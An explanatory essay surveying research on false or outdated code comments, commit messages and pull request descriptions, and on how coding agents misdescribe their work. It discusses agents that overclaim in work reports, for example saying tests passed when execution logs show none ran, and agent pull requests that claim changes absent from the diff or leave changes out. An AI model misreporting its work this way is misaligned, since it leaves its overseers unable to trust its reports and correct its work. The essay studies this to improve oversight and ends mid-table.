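# Checking whether a description of a code change is true: what research on human comments and commit messages offers for supervising AI agents

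## Comments, commit messages, pull requests and agents' reports

Programmers describe their code to one another in prose. A comment sits inside the code and explains what a nearby piece of it does. A commit message describes a saved change, and a pull request description accompanies a request that a project accept someone's work. Colleagues depend on these texts because reading them takes much less time than working through the code. The computer ignores them, so a false one triggers no error. Code is tested before release, as Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2007) observed in *iComment*, but nobody can run a test on a comment to see whether it is still true.

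AI systems called coding agents now do much of this work, including writing the prose. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the programmers' forum Stack Overflow in which 31% of developers reported using agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did. At the end of a task, an agent also writes the user a work report on what it did and found. Any of these texts can contain a mismatch, meaning a description of code, or of work on code, that the code or the record of the work does not support.

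### One small change

Suppose an online shop's program contains a Python function, a named piece of code that other parts of the program can call. It takes a batch of orders and returns the customers who placed them. The line that begins with a hash sign is a comment.

```
def buyers(orders):
    # Returns a list of customer ids, in order of purchase.
    return [order.customer_id for order in orders]
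```

A list keeps its items in order and can hold the same item twice, so a customer who ordered twice appears twice. A programmer who wants each customer only once replaces the square brackets with curly ones. In Python that turns the result into a set, a collection without duplicates and without a fixed order. The project's version control system, the software that stores every saved state of its files, can compare the old state with the new one and print a diff, the line-by-line list of what the change removed and added:

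```
 def buyers(orders):
     # Returns a list of customer ids, in order of purchase.
-    return [order.customer_id for order in orders]
+    return {order.customer_id for order in orders}
```

Software computes a diff from the files, so the diff is reliable about which lines changed, and a reader can go wrong only about what lies outside it. For example, another part of the shop's program might take the first item of `buyers(orders)` to greet the day's first customer. A set has no first item, so that code would now crash, but these four lines don't show that.

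The programmer did not update the comment, however, and it is now wrong about both the list and the order. It is an outdated comment, meaning that it was true when written but became false when the code changed. *Deep Just-In-Time Inconsistency Detection Between Comments and Source Code* (Panthaplackel, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example from the open-source project Apache Ignite. A comment described the result of a method named `nodeIds()` as an array, which is a list-like structure, and a programmer then changed the method to return a set.

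To save the change, the programmer makes a commit, a saved set of changes to a code base, and writes the commit message: "Return each buyer only once." This message is accurate, but adding "and update all callers" would make it false, since the diff touches no other function. Researchers call a mismatch between a commit message or pull request description and its diff a message-code inconsistency. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also counts messages that omit part of a change, exaggerate it or give it a purpose it does not have. Omission can be the most harmful of these. The paper describes how, in 2018, someone gave event-stream, a widely used JavaScript library, a new dependency with a hidden backdoor for stealing Bitcoin keys. The commit message described a routine update, and the backdoor went unnoticed for months. Other omissions are innocent. If the shop's programmer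 had corrected a tax rate in the same commit, the result would be a tangled commit, one that bundles unrelated changes, and a message about buyers would cover only half of it.

Finally the programmer opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the changes into the project, with a description for the reviewers who will accept or reject it. One pull request can contain many commits, and its description is usually the first thing a reviewer sees. If it includes the line "Adds a test for customers with repeat orders" and the diff contains no test, the description is false. (A test is a short piece of code that runs a function on a known input and compares the result with the right answer.)

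### Versions, differences and actions

A comment describes one version of the code, so a reader can check it against the current function. A commit message describes the difference between two versions, which the current code alone cannot confirm. For example, a reader can see that a function returns a set, but not whether it ever returned anything else. Zhang and colleagues argue that methods built for checking comments therefore do not transfer directly to commit messages.

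An agent that made the same change might end with this report: "`buyers()` now returns a set. I replaced the list that caused the duplicates, and the full test suite passes." The first sentence describes a version and the next clause describes a difference, so a reader can check both against the code or the diff. The last clause implies an action, running all of the project's tests, but the diff would be the same if the agent had run one test or none. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, list other things of this kind that reports cover, such as which version a test checked and where a change was deployed.

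Evidence of what an agent did has to come from the execution record, which logs the agent's commands, file reads and edits, along with their results. Papers also call this record a trajectory or transcript. Many agents also produce a plan, which is easy to mistake for evidence. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes the log from the plan and the report by origin. The agent wrote the plan and the report as text, whereas the log lists the operations it executed. A plan that includes "run the tests" is therefore not evidence that the tests ran.

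If the log shows that the agent never ran the full suite, its statement is an overclaim, a statement in a work report that work was done when the execution record shows it was not. Overclaims are one kind of unfaithful claim, which is any claim in a work report that the records contradict or do not support. Suppose the agent had added that the duplicates also slowed down the shop's website, without ever measuring its speed. That claim might be true, but it would still be unfaithful because nothing in the record supports it. A false report also doesn't imply bad code. Yang and colleagues note that an agent can describe an unfinished task accurately and a successful one inaccurately.

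It also matters when the check is done. Just-in-time checking happens when someone makes the change and can use both the old and the new code, while post hoc checking can use only the current code. Not having the old code matters little for a function as short as `buyers`, where the word "list" is right above a pair of curly brackets, but it is a serious loss in a function of two hundred lines. Panthaplackel and colleagues point out that the comment normally matched the old code, so a checker that can see the change only has to determine whether the change broke that match, and can start from the changed lines.

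### What a coding agent does, and what its supervisor reads

The questionnaire in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) defines a coding agent as an AI tool that can read and modify a code base over several steps on its own, planning, editing files and running commands. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. A coding agent is built around a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. Other software carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results to it. An agent asked to remove duplicate buyers would typically search the project for the function, open the file, make the edit, run some tests, read their output, edit again if one failed, and then write its report. On GitHub, the website where many projects keep their code, the exchange can go on longer. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) shows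 an agent that receives a description of a problem and opens a pull request with a detailed description. A human reviewer then objects to something, and the agent responds with another commit.

A supervisor could follow every step of this, but few seem to. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning while it worked. Afterwards they skimmed its summary of changes, and several took passing tests as proof that the code was right. One explained: "The only thing that matters is the end: what did you do?" Another read and approved every line because colleagues relied on this developer to know what the code did. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company, and most gave their agents small tasks, where skimming is less risky than on long ones.

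The survey by Wu and colleagues is larger and a year more recent, with 203 developers who answered in August and September 2026. Its respondents seem more watchful. Some 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary, and 56% said they inspected diffs. Yet 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce, and only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. A developer who reads the diff but keeps no log can catch a false statement about the code but has to take statements about the agent's actions on trust. That trust is often misplaced, since 41% said they often met agents that claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. These are volunteers' own estimates of their habits, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

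Yang and colleagues conclude that when developers hand over long stretches of work or leave an agent to run unattended, the agent's report is often the only account they read before accepting the result. Another agent may also depend on the report. When a task outlasts one session, the agent that resumes it starts from the previous session's notes, and an error in those notes becomes an assumption in its own work.

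### The AIDev dataset

Much of what researchers know about agents' descriptions comes from AIDev, a dataset that Li and colleagues assembled from public GitHub projects. It contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) from 116,211 repositories, with a cutoff date of 1 August 2025. For most of these, it has only basic facts such as title, description, dates and outcome. Detailed studies mostly use a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, a measure of popularity on GitHub. For this subset, AIDev adds the commits with their messages and file-by-file diffs, the reviewers' comments and verdicts, related problem reports, and a label assigned by a language model for the purpose of each pull request.

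The collection has since grown. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) uses a table of 71,677 pull requests by six agents that runs to October 2025. Codex accounts for 49.6% of them, so an average over the whole table largely reflects Codex.

AIDev also gives some idea of how much human attention these pull requests get. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 39.7% of those in the curated subset drew a review or comment from an account other than the author's, and 24.2% received a formal review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a similar result, that 61.4% of agent pull requests have no record of human review. Someone may still have read a pull request that has no recorded review. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, a pull request from Codex, Cursor or Claude Code appears under the name of the developer who set the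 agent to work. That developer may have read everything beforehand without leaving a record.

The dataset has two limits that affect all work built on it. It contains descriptions and diffs but no execution records, so researchers can use it to show that an agent described a change falsely, but not to check whether the agent ran the tests it mentioned. That requires logs of whole sessions, such as SWE-chat, the collection of conversations between developers and agents that Yang and colleagues used. The dataset's pull requests also date from late 2024 to 2025, so its error rates come from agents that newer ones have replaced.

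### Four numbers for judging a checker

A checker is any procedure, human or automatic, that reads a description and either raises an alarm or lets it through. Take 1,000 descriptions, of which 200 are mismatched, and a checker with these results:

| | Alarm | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 200 mismatched descriptions | 180 | 20 |
| 800 sound descriptions | 120 | 680 |

The base rate is the share of all descriptions that are mismatched, here 200 of 1,000, or 20%. Recall is the share of mismatches that the checker catches, here 180 of 200, or 90%. Specificity is the share of sound descriptions that it passes, here 680 of 800, or 85%. Precision is the share of its alarms that are right, here 180 of 300, or 60%.

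Precision depends heavily on how common mismatches are. If only 20 of 1,000 descriptions are mismatched, the same checker catches 18 of them but also flags 147 (15%) of the 980 sound ones, so only about one alarm in nine is correct. Both low and high mismatch rates occur in practice. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, flagged 1.7% of 23,247 agent pull requests as highly inconsistent, while Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of 435 work reports.

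### From comments to agents' accounts

Research on the problem began with descriptions written by people. *Do code and comments co-evolve?* (2007) examined whether programmers change comments along with the code they describe. The same year, Tan and colleagues presented iComment, the first tool to check comments automatically, which turned comments into rules and checked the code against them. Other rule-based checkers followed, each for a narrow class of error. According to *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* (2024), researchers then turned to models trained on past changes. An early model, from 2018, used 64 hand-chosen features, and Panthaplackel and colleagues introduced neural networks in 2020. Large language models came next, and they can judge a description without being trained for that task. Zhang and colleagues tested six of them on commit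 messages. In 2025 and 2026 researchers turned to agents' accounts of their own work, studying both false claims, as in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), and omissions, as in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026).

Most of the older work assumes that the author is a busy person. Tan and colleagues attribute outdated comments to programmers who lack the time or motivation to update them, or who forget. That explanation may not apply to an agent, which can rewrite a comment in the same step as the code. The older checkers compared text with code and never had to check whether someone had run a test. Anyone who supervises agents therefore needs to know which explanations for false descriptions, and which methods for detecting them, still apply when the author is an AI agent.

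## Why people's comments and commit messages stop matching the code

The usual explanation for an outdated comment is that a busy programmer changed the code and forgot to update the comment. Researchers have repeated this explanation more often than they have tested it. Most of their evidence comes from version control histories, which record every change to the code and its comments but not the programmers' reasons.

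### How often comments change along with the code

*Do code and comments co-evolve?* reports that in three open-source projects, 97% of the comment changes prompted by a code change were made in the same revision (saved version) as the code. This figure leaves out comments that nobody updated. A programmer who modifies ten functions and corrects one of their comments in the same revision scores 100%, even if the other nine comments are now false.

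*Analyzing the co-evolution of comments and source code* (Fluri, Würsch and colleagues, 2009), a follow-up study, covered eight programs. In six of them, code and comments changed together in 90% of cases. To the researchers' surprise, this did not hold for changes to a program's API, the set of functions it offers to other programs. Programmers changed the API first and documented the change in a later revision. In the meantime, people outside the project could be working from outdated descriptions.

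To learn how often programmers change code without changing its comments, researchers have to start from the code changes. Wen, Nagy and colleagues (2019) did this in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Code-Comment Inconsistencies* for 3.3 million commits in 1,500 popular Java projects. Their software compared the grammatical structure of each file before and after every commit, so it could tell a renamed variable from a new condition. They then checked whether the same commit added, edited or deleted a comment belonging to the method (Java's word for a function) or the comment describing the class that contains it. To separate the effects of different kinds of change, they counted a method only when the commit had made one kind of change to it.

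| Kind of code change | Method comment also changed | Class comment also changed |
|---|---|---|
| Lambda expression (a small unnamed function) | 1% | 7% |
| Call to another method | 2% | 6% |
| Fixed value, such as a number or a piece of text | 3% | 4% |
| Array | 4% | 5% |
| Loop | 6% | 4% |
| Name | 6% | 5% |
| Condition (`if` or `switch`) | 14% | 14% |
| Variable declaration | 69% | 19% |
| Constructor (the code that creates an object) | 6% | 83% |

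Programmers were least likely to edit a comment after the kinds of change in the top six rows. Across all kinds, 7% of code changes came with an edit to a method comment and 13% with an edit to a class comment. Between 13% and 20% therefore came with at least one of these edits, depending on how often the two occurred together.

The measured rate at which developers update comments along with code depends heavily on what is counted. In *Understanding the Rationale for Updating a Function's Comment*, Malik, Chowdhury and colleagues (2008) counted modified functions rather than single edits in four large C projects. From their totals, the comment was updated in 38% of modifications in the database PostgreSQL, 67% in the compiler GCC, 80% in the operating system FreeBSD and 82% in the clustering software GCluster. One modification can include dozens of small edits, so it has many more chances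 to involve a comment than a single edit does. Malik and colleagues also left out routine changes such as re-indenting the code, which rarely call for a new comment.

Neither set of figures measures errors. In the 80% or more of cases where Wen and colleagues saw no comment change, the comment often did not need one, because most edits do not affect anything a comment describes. If someone renamed the variable `order` to `purchase` in the original version of `buyers`, the comment about a list of customer ids would still be true. Wen and colleagues state that they do not regard an unchanged comment as bad practice. A changed comment may also be inaccurate, since the programmer may only have corrected its spelling.

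Estimating the error rate itself requires reading the comments. In *Taxonomy of inline code comment smells*, Jabrayilzade, Yurtoğlu and Tüzün (2024) classified 2,447 inline comments from eight Java and Python projects and judged only 19 of them, or 0.8%, to be misleading. The share ranged from zero to 2.2% between projects. This is probably an undercount, because the readers were outsiders to the projects and took only about a minute per comment in a trial run. When they asked the developers of one project, Light-4j, to clarify a comment they had classed as merely vague, the developers replied that it was misleading.

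Even a rate below 1% can mean many false comments in a large project. The machine learning library scikit-learn had almost 15,000 such comments, so a rate of 0.8% would mean more than a hundred false ones. Because false comments are so rare, most of a checker's alarms would be mistaken unless it almost never flagged a true comment.

### Mismatches that people later repaired

To see what real mismatches look like, Wen and colleagues also searched the same projects for commit messages that contained a form of "update" or "outdate" together with "comment". They read 500 of the 3,641 commits they found. Of these, 138 had nothing to do with code comments, and the researchers sorted the other 362 into 69 types of comment change. Only 25 of the types concerned mismatches. The rest covered changes such as rewording and added detail. Two people classified each commit and disagreed on 51% of them,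 which suggests the types are not sharply separated.

Renaming was a recurring cause. In the Alluxio project, a programmer renamed a variable from `mIn` to `mStream`. The change affected several methods, but only `openStream()` mentioned the variable in its comment, and the programmer overlooked that comment. It kept referring to `mIn` until someone corrected it 20 days later.

A case from the bitcoinj project was potentially more harmful. Connection timeouts did not work because the code contained `connectionTimeoutMillis`, a misspelling of the setting `connectTimeoutMillis`. A programmer fixed the code, but a comment in the same class still had the wrong spelling in an example of how to use the setting. Anyone who copied the example would have brought the bug back.

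Some comments in the collection were never true. A developer of a QR code generator had copied a comment from one calculation to another that worked differently. Other comments became false without any change to the code. A comment in PSI Probe, a monitoring tool for the web server Tomcat, explained how the project supported a version of Tomcat that had not come out yet, and it became obsolete when that version was released. A just-in-time checker that starts from code changes would not have checked this comment.

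Somebody noticed each of these mismatches, fixed it and mentioned it in a commit message. The collection is therefore a guide to which kinds exist, but not to how common each kind is, and it contains none of the mismatches still in the code.

### Forgetting, lack of time and lack of motivation

Many papers name a cause in passing. Fluri and colleagues attribute neglected comments to lack of time or to programmers' "obliviousness". Gao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *Automating the Removal of Obsolete TODO Comments*, blame "time constraints or carelessness" when a programmer completes a task but leaves its TODO comment in place. *Automated Commit Message Generation with Large Language Models* (2024) attributes poor commit messages to a lack of time or motivation. None of them measured these causes.

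The best evidence on causes comes from *Suboptimal Comments in Java Projects* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023). The researchers studied comment changes that programmers made independently of any code change, reasoning that such a change usually repairs a comment that was already deficient. These made up 15.5% of the 24 million comment changes in 4,392 Java projects. The researchers read 3,533 of them and found a reason in the commit messages for only 400.

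In 165 of the 400 cases, a programmer was bringing comments into line with a convention, often because project members had different views on what a comment should contain. Some projects, for instance, require the author's name in comments, while others forbid it. Another 134 cases involved a tool that checks or generates comments. The last 101, which Wang and colleagues label procrastination, were outdated or duplicate comments that somebody should have dealt with earlier.

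By this count, delay accounts for only a quarter of the 400 repairs. But most of the repairs added missing comments, deleted useless ones or tidied the format, which had little to do with whether a comment was true. Programmers fixed an inconsistency between comment and code in just 19 cases, 14 of them in the procrastination group. This supports the usual explanation less than it seems to, because the researchers assigned outdated comments to that group by definition. An outdated comment shows that nobody updated it in time, but not whether the programmer forgot, was in a hurry or never knew the comment existed.

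The evidence about motivation is somewhat better. Wang and colleagues surveyed 80 active developers, most of whom had experience with tools that check comments. A third (33.8%) said that they or others in their projects often or always ignored the tools' warnings, and almost as many said this happened sometimes. When asked why, 71.4% said that developers consider most warnings non-critical, and 26.8% said that developers save up small problems and fix them together.

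The project histories fit the second answer. Of 98 comment repairs that involved a checking tool, 85 were in commits that changed more than ten files, and 57 were in commits that changed more than a hundred. Forgetting cannot be the whole explanation, since developers had the tool to remind them. But such tools mainly check for missing parts and bad formatting, and a developer who ignores those warnings might still correct a false statement.

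Jabrayilzade and colleagues submitted 45 fixes for poor comments to the eight projects they had studied. Maintainers accepted 11, rejected 30 and ignored 4. The maintainers of Requests, a Python library, replied that they did not take minor changes. Some of the fixes were for comments that were only superfluous or unclear, so the low acceptance rate does not mean that maintainers are content with false ones. But somebody has to review a correction after it is written, and the rejections suggest that a project may decide a comment is not worth that effort.

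Time pressure has the least evidence as a cause. Malik and colleagues came closest to testing it when they trained a statistical model to predict whether a programmer who modified a function would also update its comment. The model used 29 facts about the function, the change, the programmer and the date. With only facts about the change, such as how many function calls were added or removed, the model was wrong in 28% to 35% of cases, depending on the project. With only facts about people and timing, it was wrong in 33% to 42%. With all 29 facts, it was wrong in 21% to 28%.

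The content of a change was a better guide to whether programmers updated the comments than its author or date, though those also helped somewhat. The day of the week was among the more useful facts about timing. Malik and colleagues suggest that programmers may be lazy or rushed at the end of the week, but their results do not show which days were worse, and they had no data on workload. Whether programmers were changing their own code or someone else's made no noticeable difference, although the researchers had expected them to update comments more often in other people's code.

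Functions with many comments were more likely to have their comments updated, so well-documented code tended to stay well documented. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that projects whose guidelines specified where to comment or what to write needed a smaller share of separate repairs later. The guidelines may not be the reason, since careful teams may be more likely to write them. Only 15.5% of the 600 projects that Wang and colleagues examined had any guidelines for comments. They found violations in 59 of the 69 projects whose rules they could test automatically.

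### Distance from the code, and the absence of tests

A programmer can only correct a comment after noticing it, and the comment may be far from the line that makes it false. In Alluxio, the variable changed in many places and the comment mentioned it in one. In bitcoinj, the faulty example was in a separate comment from the corrected line. The counts by Wang and colleagues are consistent with this. They cover 127 repairs of inconsistent Javadoc comments, the structured descriptions placed above Java classes and methods. The largest group, 55 repairs, involved links and references to something elsewhere. A link breaks when somebody moves or deletes its target, and that person may never open the file that contains the link.

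Some developers have acted on this explanation. Wen and colleagues describe a commit in a JetBrains project with the message "remove comment that can be very easily outdated". The developer moved three paragraphs out of a class description and put each one next to the lines it explained. The developers of Apache Groovy replaced a comment's list of every supported Java version with a reference to the variable that holds the list, so the comment no longer needed an update for each new version. These are sensible precautions, but none of these studies compared similar comments at different distances from the code, so the evidence for an effect of distance is still a pattern across cases.

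The remaining explanation is that no test checks a comment. A bug in bitcoinj comes close to a natural experiment, because the same wrong word appeared in both the code and a comment. A programmer found and fixed the word in the code, where it stopped timeouts from working, but left it in the comment, where it had no effect on the program.

Other false comments have stayed in the code for much longer. Gao and colleagues found a note in ClusterFuzz, a Google project, telling developers to remove a piece of code "once refactor is complete". Someone removed the code, but the note stayed for more than a year. Wen and colleagues give two similar examples. The developers of Apache Cordova for Android converted a class into a different kind of structure in 2012 but didn't correct its description until 2013. A file in Apache Groovy still had the old license notice in 2011, four years after the project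 changed its license.

The absence of tests explains why mismatches last, though not why they begin. Unlike forgetting or haste, it doesn't depend on the author's state of mind, so it applies to any author, including an AI agent.

### Outdated comments and bugs

In Jabrayilzade and colleagues' survey of 41 practitioners, 90% said that misleading comments make code harder to maintain or understand, a higher share than for any other kind of poor comment. Most also said that they rarely came across misleading comments. The evidence on whether these comments lead to bugs is mixed.

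The most direct evidence that outdated comments can cause bugs comes from Tan and colleagues' test of iComment. *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* recounts that they found two outdated comments in Mozilla's code that had caused new bugs in later versions. Two cases show that this happens, but not how often.

Larger studies rely on statistics. Ibrahim and colleagues (2012) examined FreeBSD, PostgreSQL and the programming environment Eclipse. They treated a change as inconsistent whenever someone changed code without its comment, or a comment without its code. Adding counts of such changes to a model that predicts future bugs improved its predictions. According to a summary by Wen and colleagues, the risk of bugs rose with abnormal behavior, such as leaving a comment unchanged in a part of the program where people always update comments. The researchers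 did not read the comments, so they could not tell a false comment from one that needed no change. They linked bugs to breaks in routine, and unusual or hurried work could cause both.

Radmanesh and colleagues (2024) tried to repair this weakness in *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* by having a language model, GPT-3.5, read the comments. From eight Apache projects they took a random sample of commits that had introduced a bug and an equal number that had not. They compared the methods in each commit with earlier versions from the previous seven days. For every method that differed, the model judged whether the comment in the later version matched the code. The totals were as follows:

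| | Commit introduced a bug | Commit did not |
|---|---|---|
| Comment did not match the code | 5,067 | 3,313 |
| Comment matched the code | 34,183 | 33,962 |

Of the methods with mismatched comments, 5,067 came from bug-introducing commits and 3,313 did not, which gives odds of 1.53. For the other methods, the counts were 34,183 and 33,962, which gives odds of 1.01. The odds ratio is therefore 1.52, where 1 would mean no association. This ratio is the basis for the paper's statement that inconsistent changes are about 1.5 times more likely to lead to a bug. A second set of totals in the paper for the same seven days gives a ratio of 1.42. Ratios for individual projects ranged from 0.72 to 2.68.

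This is a correlation, and it could arise without any programmer being misled. A large, hurried commit is more likely both to contain a bug and to leave comments out of date, and the researchers don't describe adjusting for a commit's size, author or difficulty. The comparison also covers everything up to and including the commit with the bug, so the comment may have become false only in that commit, in which case it cannot have misled the person who wrote the bug.

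The comment can also be right and the code wrong, as in 33 of the 60 mismatches that iComment found. A programmer who breaks a rule that the comment correctly states creates a bug and a mismatch at the same time, so the mismatch is a sign of the bug rather than its cause.

When Radmanesh and colleagues repeated the analysis with a period of 14 days, the odds ratio fell to 1.14. For the earlier of the two weeks alone it was 0.95, which means no positive association. They conclude that outdated comments do most of their harm soon after they arise. However, one would expect a false comment to keep misleading people until someone corrects it. A short stretch of careless work that produced both the bug and the outdated comment would explain the decline at least as well.

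The correlation is useful to code reviewers whatever its cause. A comment that contradicts the code is a reason to examine the code more closely as well as to correct the comment.

### Commit messages that leave things out

A commit message describes the difference between two versions of the code that never change afterwards, so it can't go out of date as a comment can. If the message is wrong, it was wrong when it was written. The explanation must then be how much effort the author made or how much the message had to cover, not a failure to update it. A pull request description can go out of date, because its author may add commits after writing it.

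In a survey of developers for *What Makes a Good Commit Message?* (2022), about 93% said that a message should summarize what changed and describe why the change was necessary. A reader can check the summary against the diff, but may have to look for the reasons in the problem report or the discussion that led to the change, because the diff doesn't contain them. *Automated Commit Message Generation with Large Language Models* describes later work that took this into account by judging messages together with their linked pull requests and problem reports.

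Commit messages often don't explain why a particular line changed. When Wang and colleagues tried to find out why programmers had changed 3,533 comments, the commit messages gave enough information in only 11% of cases. Most of the others were empty, uninformative ("Fix javadoc") or about something else. Some of these messages may still be good, since a message can describe the main purpose of a commit well without mentioning a small change to a comment.

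A commit message can say very little without being false. "Fix javadoc" may be accurate, and an empty message contradicts nothing, so a checker that looks only for contradictions would give an empty message the top score. To avoid this, it has to check both whether the diff supports each statement in the message and whether the message accounts for each important part of the diff.

The second question matters most for tangled commits, where even a conscientious author may describe only the main change. The data from Wang and colleagues contain a mild form of this. They confirmed 3,533 comment changes as independent of the code, of which 399 were in commits that changed only comments. The other 89% were in commits that also changed code, though the code changes had not prompted them. One such commit had the message "add a test which proves the problem", which doesn't explain the comment change.

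Many of these commits were also very large, with 57% of the comment changes in commits that changed over ten files and 26% in commits that changed over a hundred. No short message can describe changes to a hundred files in any detail. The sample exaggerates how common such commits are, since a commit that alters many comments is more likely to appear in it. Bundling a comment fix with other work is also less serious than hiding a change in behavior, but the same habit can leave an important change unmentioned.

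Incomplete commit messages also skew the research, so what researchers know about why descriptions fail comes disproportionately from programmers who describe their work well. Wen and colleagues searched commit messages for examples of repaired comments, so they could not find repairs that the messages left out. More than a quarter of the 500 results were also irrelevant. Malik and colleagues used messages to identify and exclude routine maintenance, and Wang and colleagues took programmers' reasons from them.

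### Leaving things out on purpose

Sometimes an author has a good reason to leave important facts out of a commit message. Suppose the programmers of the online shop discover that one customer can see another's orders, and their code is public and used by other shops. If the commit message describes the flaw, anyone who reads the message can attack shops that have not yet installed the fix. The programmers might therefore write "Tidy up order lookup" and publish a full explanation once most shops have updated. What the message says is true, but it omits the most important fact about the change. A checker would be right to flag it as incomplete, even though the programmers are right not to change it.

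It is hard to tell how often this happens, because a successful quiet fix looks like ordinary maintenance. Researchers often look for security work by searching for formal identifiers, such as the CVE numbers that a public catalogue gives to known vulnerabilities. Rooijendijk, Treude and Wessel (2026) point out in *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* that this misses discussions in plain language, such as a reviewer's remark about unauthorized access. They plan to search for both in pull requests by people, bots and coding agents, then scan the code for vulnerabilities before and after each change. This should show whether vulnerabilities are actually fixed when people, bots or agents discuss security. But they plan to scan only pull requests in which the search finds some mention of security, so they would still miss a fix described in neutral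 words.

In the event-stream backdoor of 2018, the omission helped an attack instead of preventing one. In both cases, an unremarkable message accompanies a change with serious consequences for security, so a reader cannot infer the author's intention from the wording. To tell the two apart, the reader has to examine what the change does, including any outside code it brings in.

Research on human descriptions has paid little attention to authors who mean to mislead. Malik and colleagues considered 29 possible influences on whether someone updates a comment, from the complexity of the function to the month of the year, but did not include the author's honesty. Wang and colleagues attribute deficient comments to differing conventions, tools and delay. Jabrayilzade and colleagues define a misleading comment as one that does not accurately represent what the code does, and they attribute such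 comments to forgotten updates and careless copying. It is reasonable to assume that comments are written honestly, because programmers seldom gain anything from a false comment in their own project. But this assumption also affects which mismatches researchers collect. Wen and colleagues took theirs from commits in which somebody openly announced a correction, and a person who had planted a false description would have no reason to announce a correction.

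## How AI agents misdescribe their work, and why

A coding agent writes its pull request descriptions and work reports just after doing the work, so most false statements in them are false from the start, unlike those in outdated comments. The error rates given earlier, 1.7% of pull requests and 37% of work reports, can both be right because they measure different things.

### A similarity score for pull requests

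Gong and colleagues took 23,247 closed pull requests by five agents from AIDev's curated subset and measured how far each description, including its title, departed from the diff. Reading so many by hand was impractical, so they computed a similarity score between 0 and 1 from three signals:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

The scope signal compares the length of the description with the amount of changed code. The file-type signal is high if the pull request changed the kinds of file that the description mentions, such as tests or documentation. The task-type signal is high if the description's wording fits the pull request's label, such as "bug fix" or "feature". File type has the largest weight because it gives the most concrete evidence. Pull requests that score below 0.61 are classed as highly inconsistent.

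Suppose an agent fixes the online shop's `buyers` function and describes its pull request as "Fix duplicate customers in `buyers()` and add a test for repeat orders". The diff changes one line of code and contains no test. The description is slightly long for a small change, so we might give it 0.8 for scope. It gets 1 for task type because it reads like a bug fix, but 0 for file type because the test file is missing. The score is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.54, which is below the threshold.

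Suppose the description instead ends with "and update all callers", which is just as false. Callers are ordinary code, and the diff changes a code file, so the file-type signal is 1 and the score rises to 0.94. A file-type signal of 0 always causes an alarm, since the other two signals contribute at most 0.6. A pull request with the right types of file can get 0 for scope or for task type and still reach 0.7. The score is therefore suited to catching descriptions that mention tests or documentation missing from the diff, but it can easily miss false statements about what the code does.

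To check the score, two of the researchers labeled 600 pull requests as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned, and counted the partially aligned ones as aligned. The score flagged 31 of the 600, and 23 of those were misaligned (a precision of 0.742). It missed 19 of the 42 misaligned pull requests (a recall of 0.548). An embedding model, which converts texts into numbers so that software can compare their meaning, did much worse. It flagged 60% of all the pull requests, and only 8% of those it flagged in the labeled sample were misaligned.

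AIDev's labels may explain some of the score's false alarms, but they cannot explain many. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (2026) reports that 29.0% of the agent pull requests labeled as documentation work change no documentation file, but the score flagged only 1.0% of documentation pull requests.

In total, the score flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. The real rate of serious mismatches is probably higher, because the score misses many. In the labeled sample, 19 of the 569 pull requests it did not flag were misaligned. If the same share held for all unflagged pull requests, about 760 more would be misaligned and the true rate would be about 4.6%. That is probably an overestimate, because the researchers chose the sample partly by score, and it contained three times the usual share of flagged cases.

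### Changes claimed but absent

Gong and colleagues classified what was wrong with the descriptions in a broader set of 432 pull requests that were partially or fully misaligned. A language model proposed eight types of mismatch, and two people refined the definitions and sorted the cases by hand. In 45.4% of cases, the description claimed changes that the diff did not contain. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% had placeholder or incomplete text. The other five types made up 13.8%.

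The most common type of mismatch depends on the agent. In 74.0% of GitHub Copilot's mismatches, the description included changes that weren't in the code, but Cursor and Devin most often left changes out of the description (52.8% and 41.0% of their mismatches). Omission was also the main problem in refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing its behavior. When reviewing a refactoring by Cursor, it therefore makes sense to start from the diff and look for changes that the description doesn't mention. For a Copilot pull request, it makes more sense to start from the description and look for each change in the diff.

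It isn't clear whether agents describe changes less accurately than people do. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared 33,596 agent pull requests with 6,618 human ones. Agents' commit messages scored higher for similarity in meaning (0.72 against 0.68), while people's pull request descriptions matched their commits better (0.88 against 0.86). Both differences are small, and the embedding model's poor result suggests that similarity in meaning is a weak indicator of whether a description is true.

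A clearer difference is length. In *Agent or Human?* (2026), Claude Code's typical commit message had 73 words, compared with 10 for human messages in the same projects. People's messages often say too little. A longer message can cover more of the change, but it also contains more statements that could be false and takes longer to check.

### Whether false descriptions cause rejection

Projects accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Gong and colleagues take this as a sign that unreliable descriptions undermine trust in agents. However, 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests came from Copilot, and projects accepted only eight of those. The published rates for each agent make it possible to leave Copilot out:

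| Agents | Accepted if flagged | Accepted if not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 28.3% | 80.0% |
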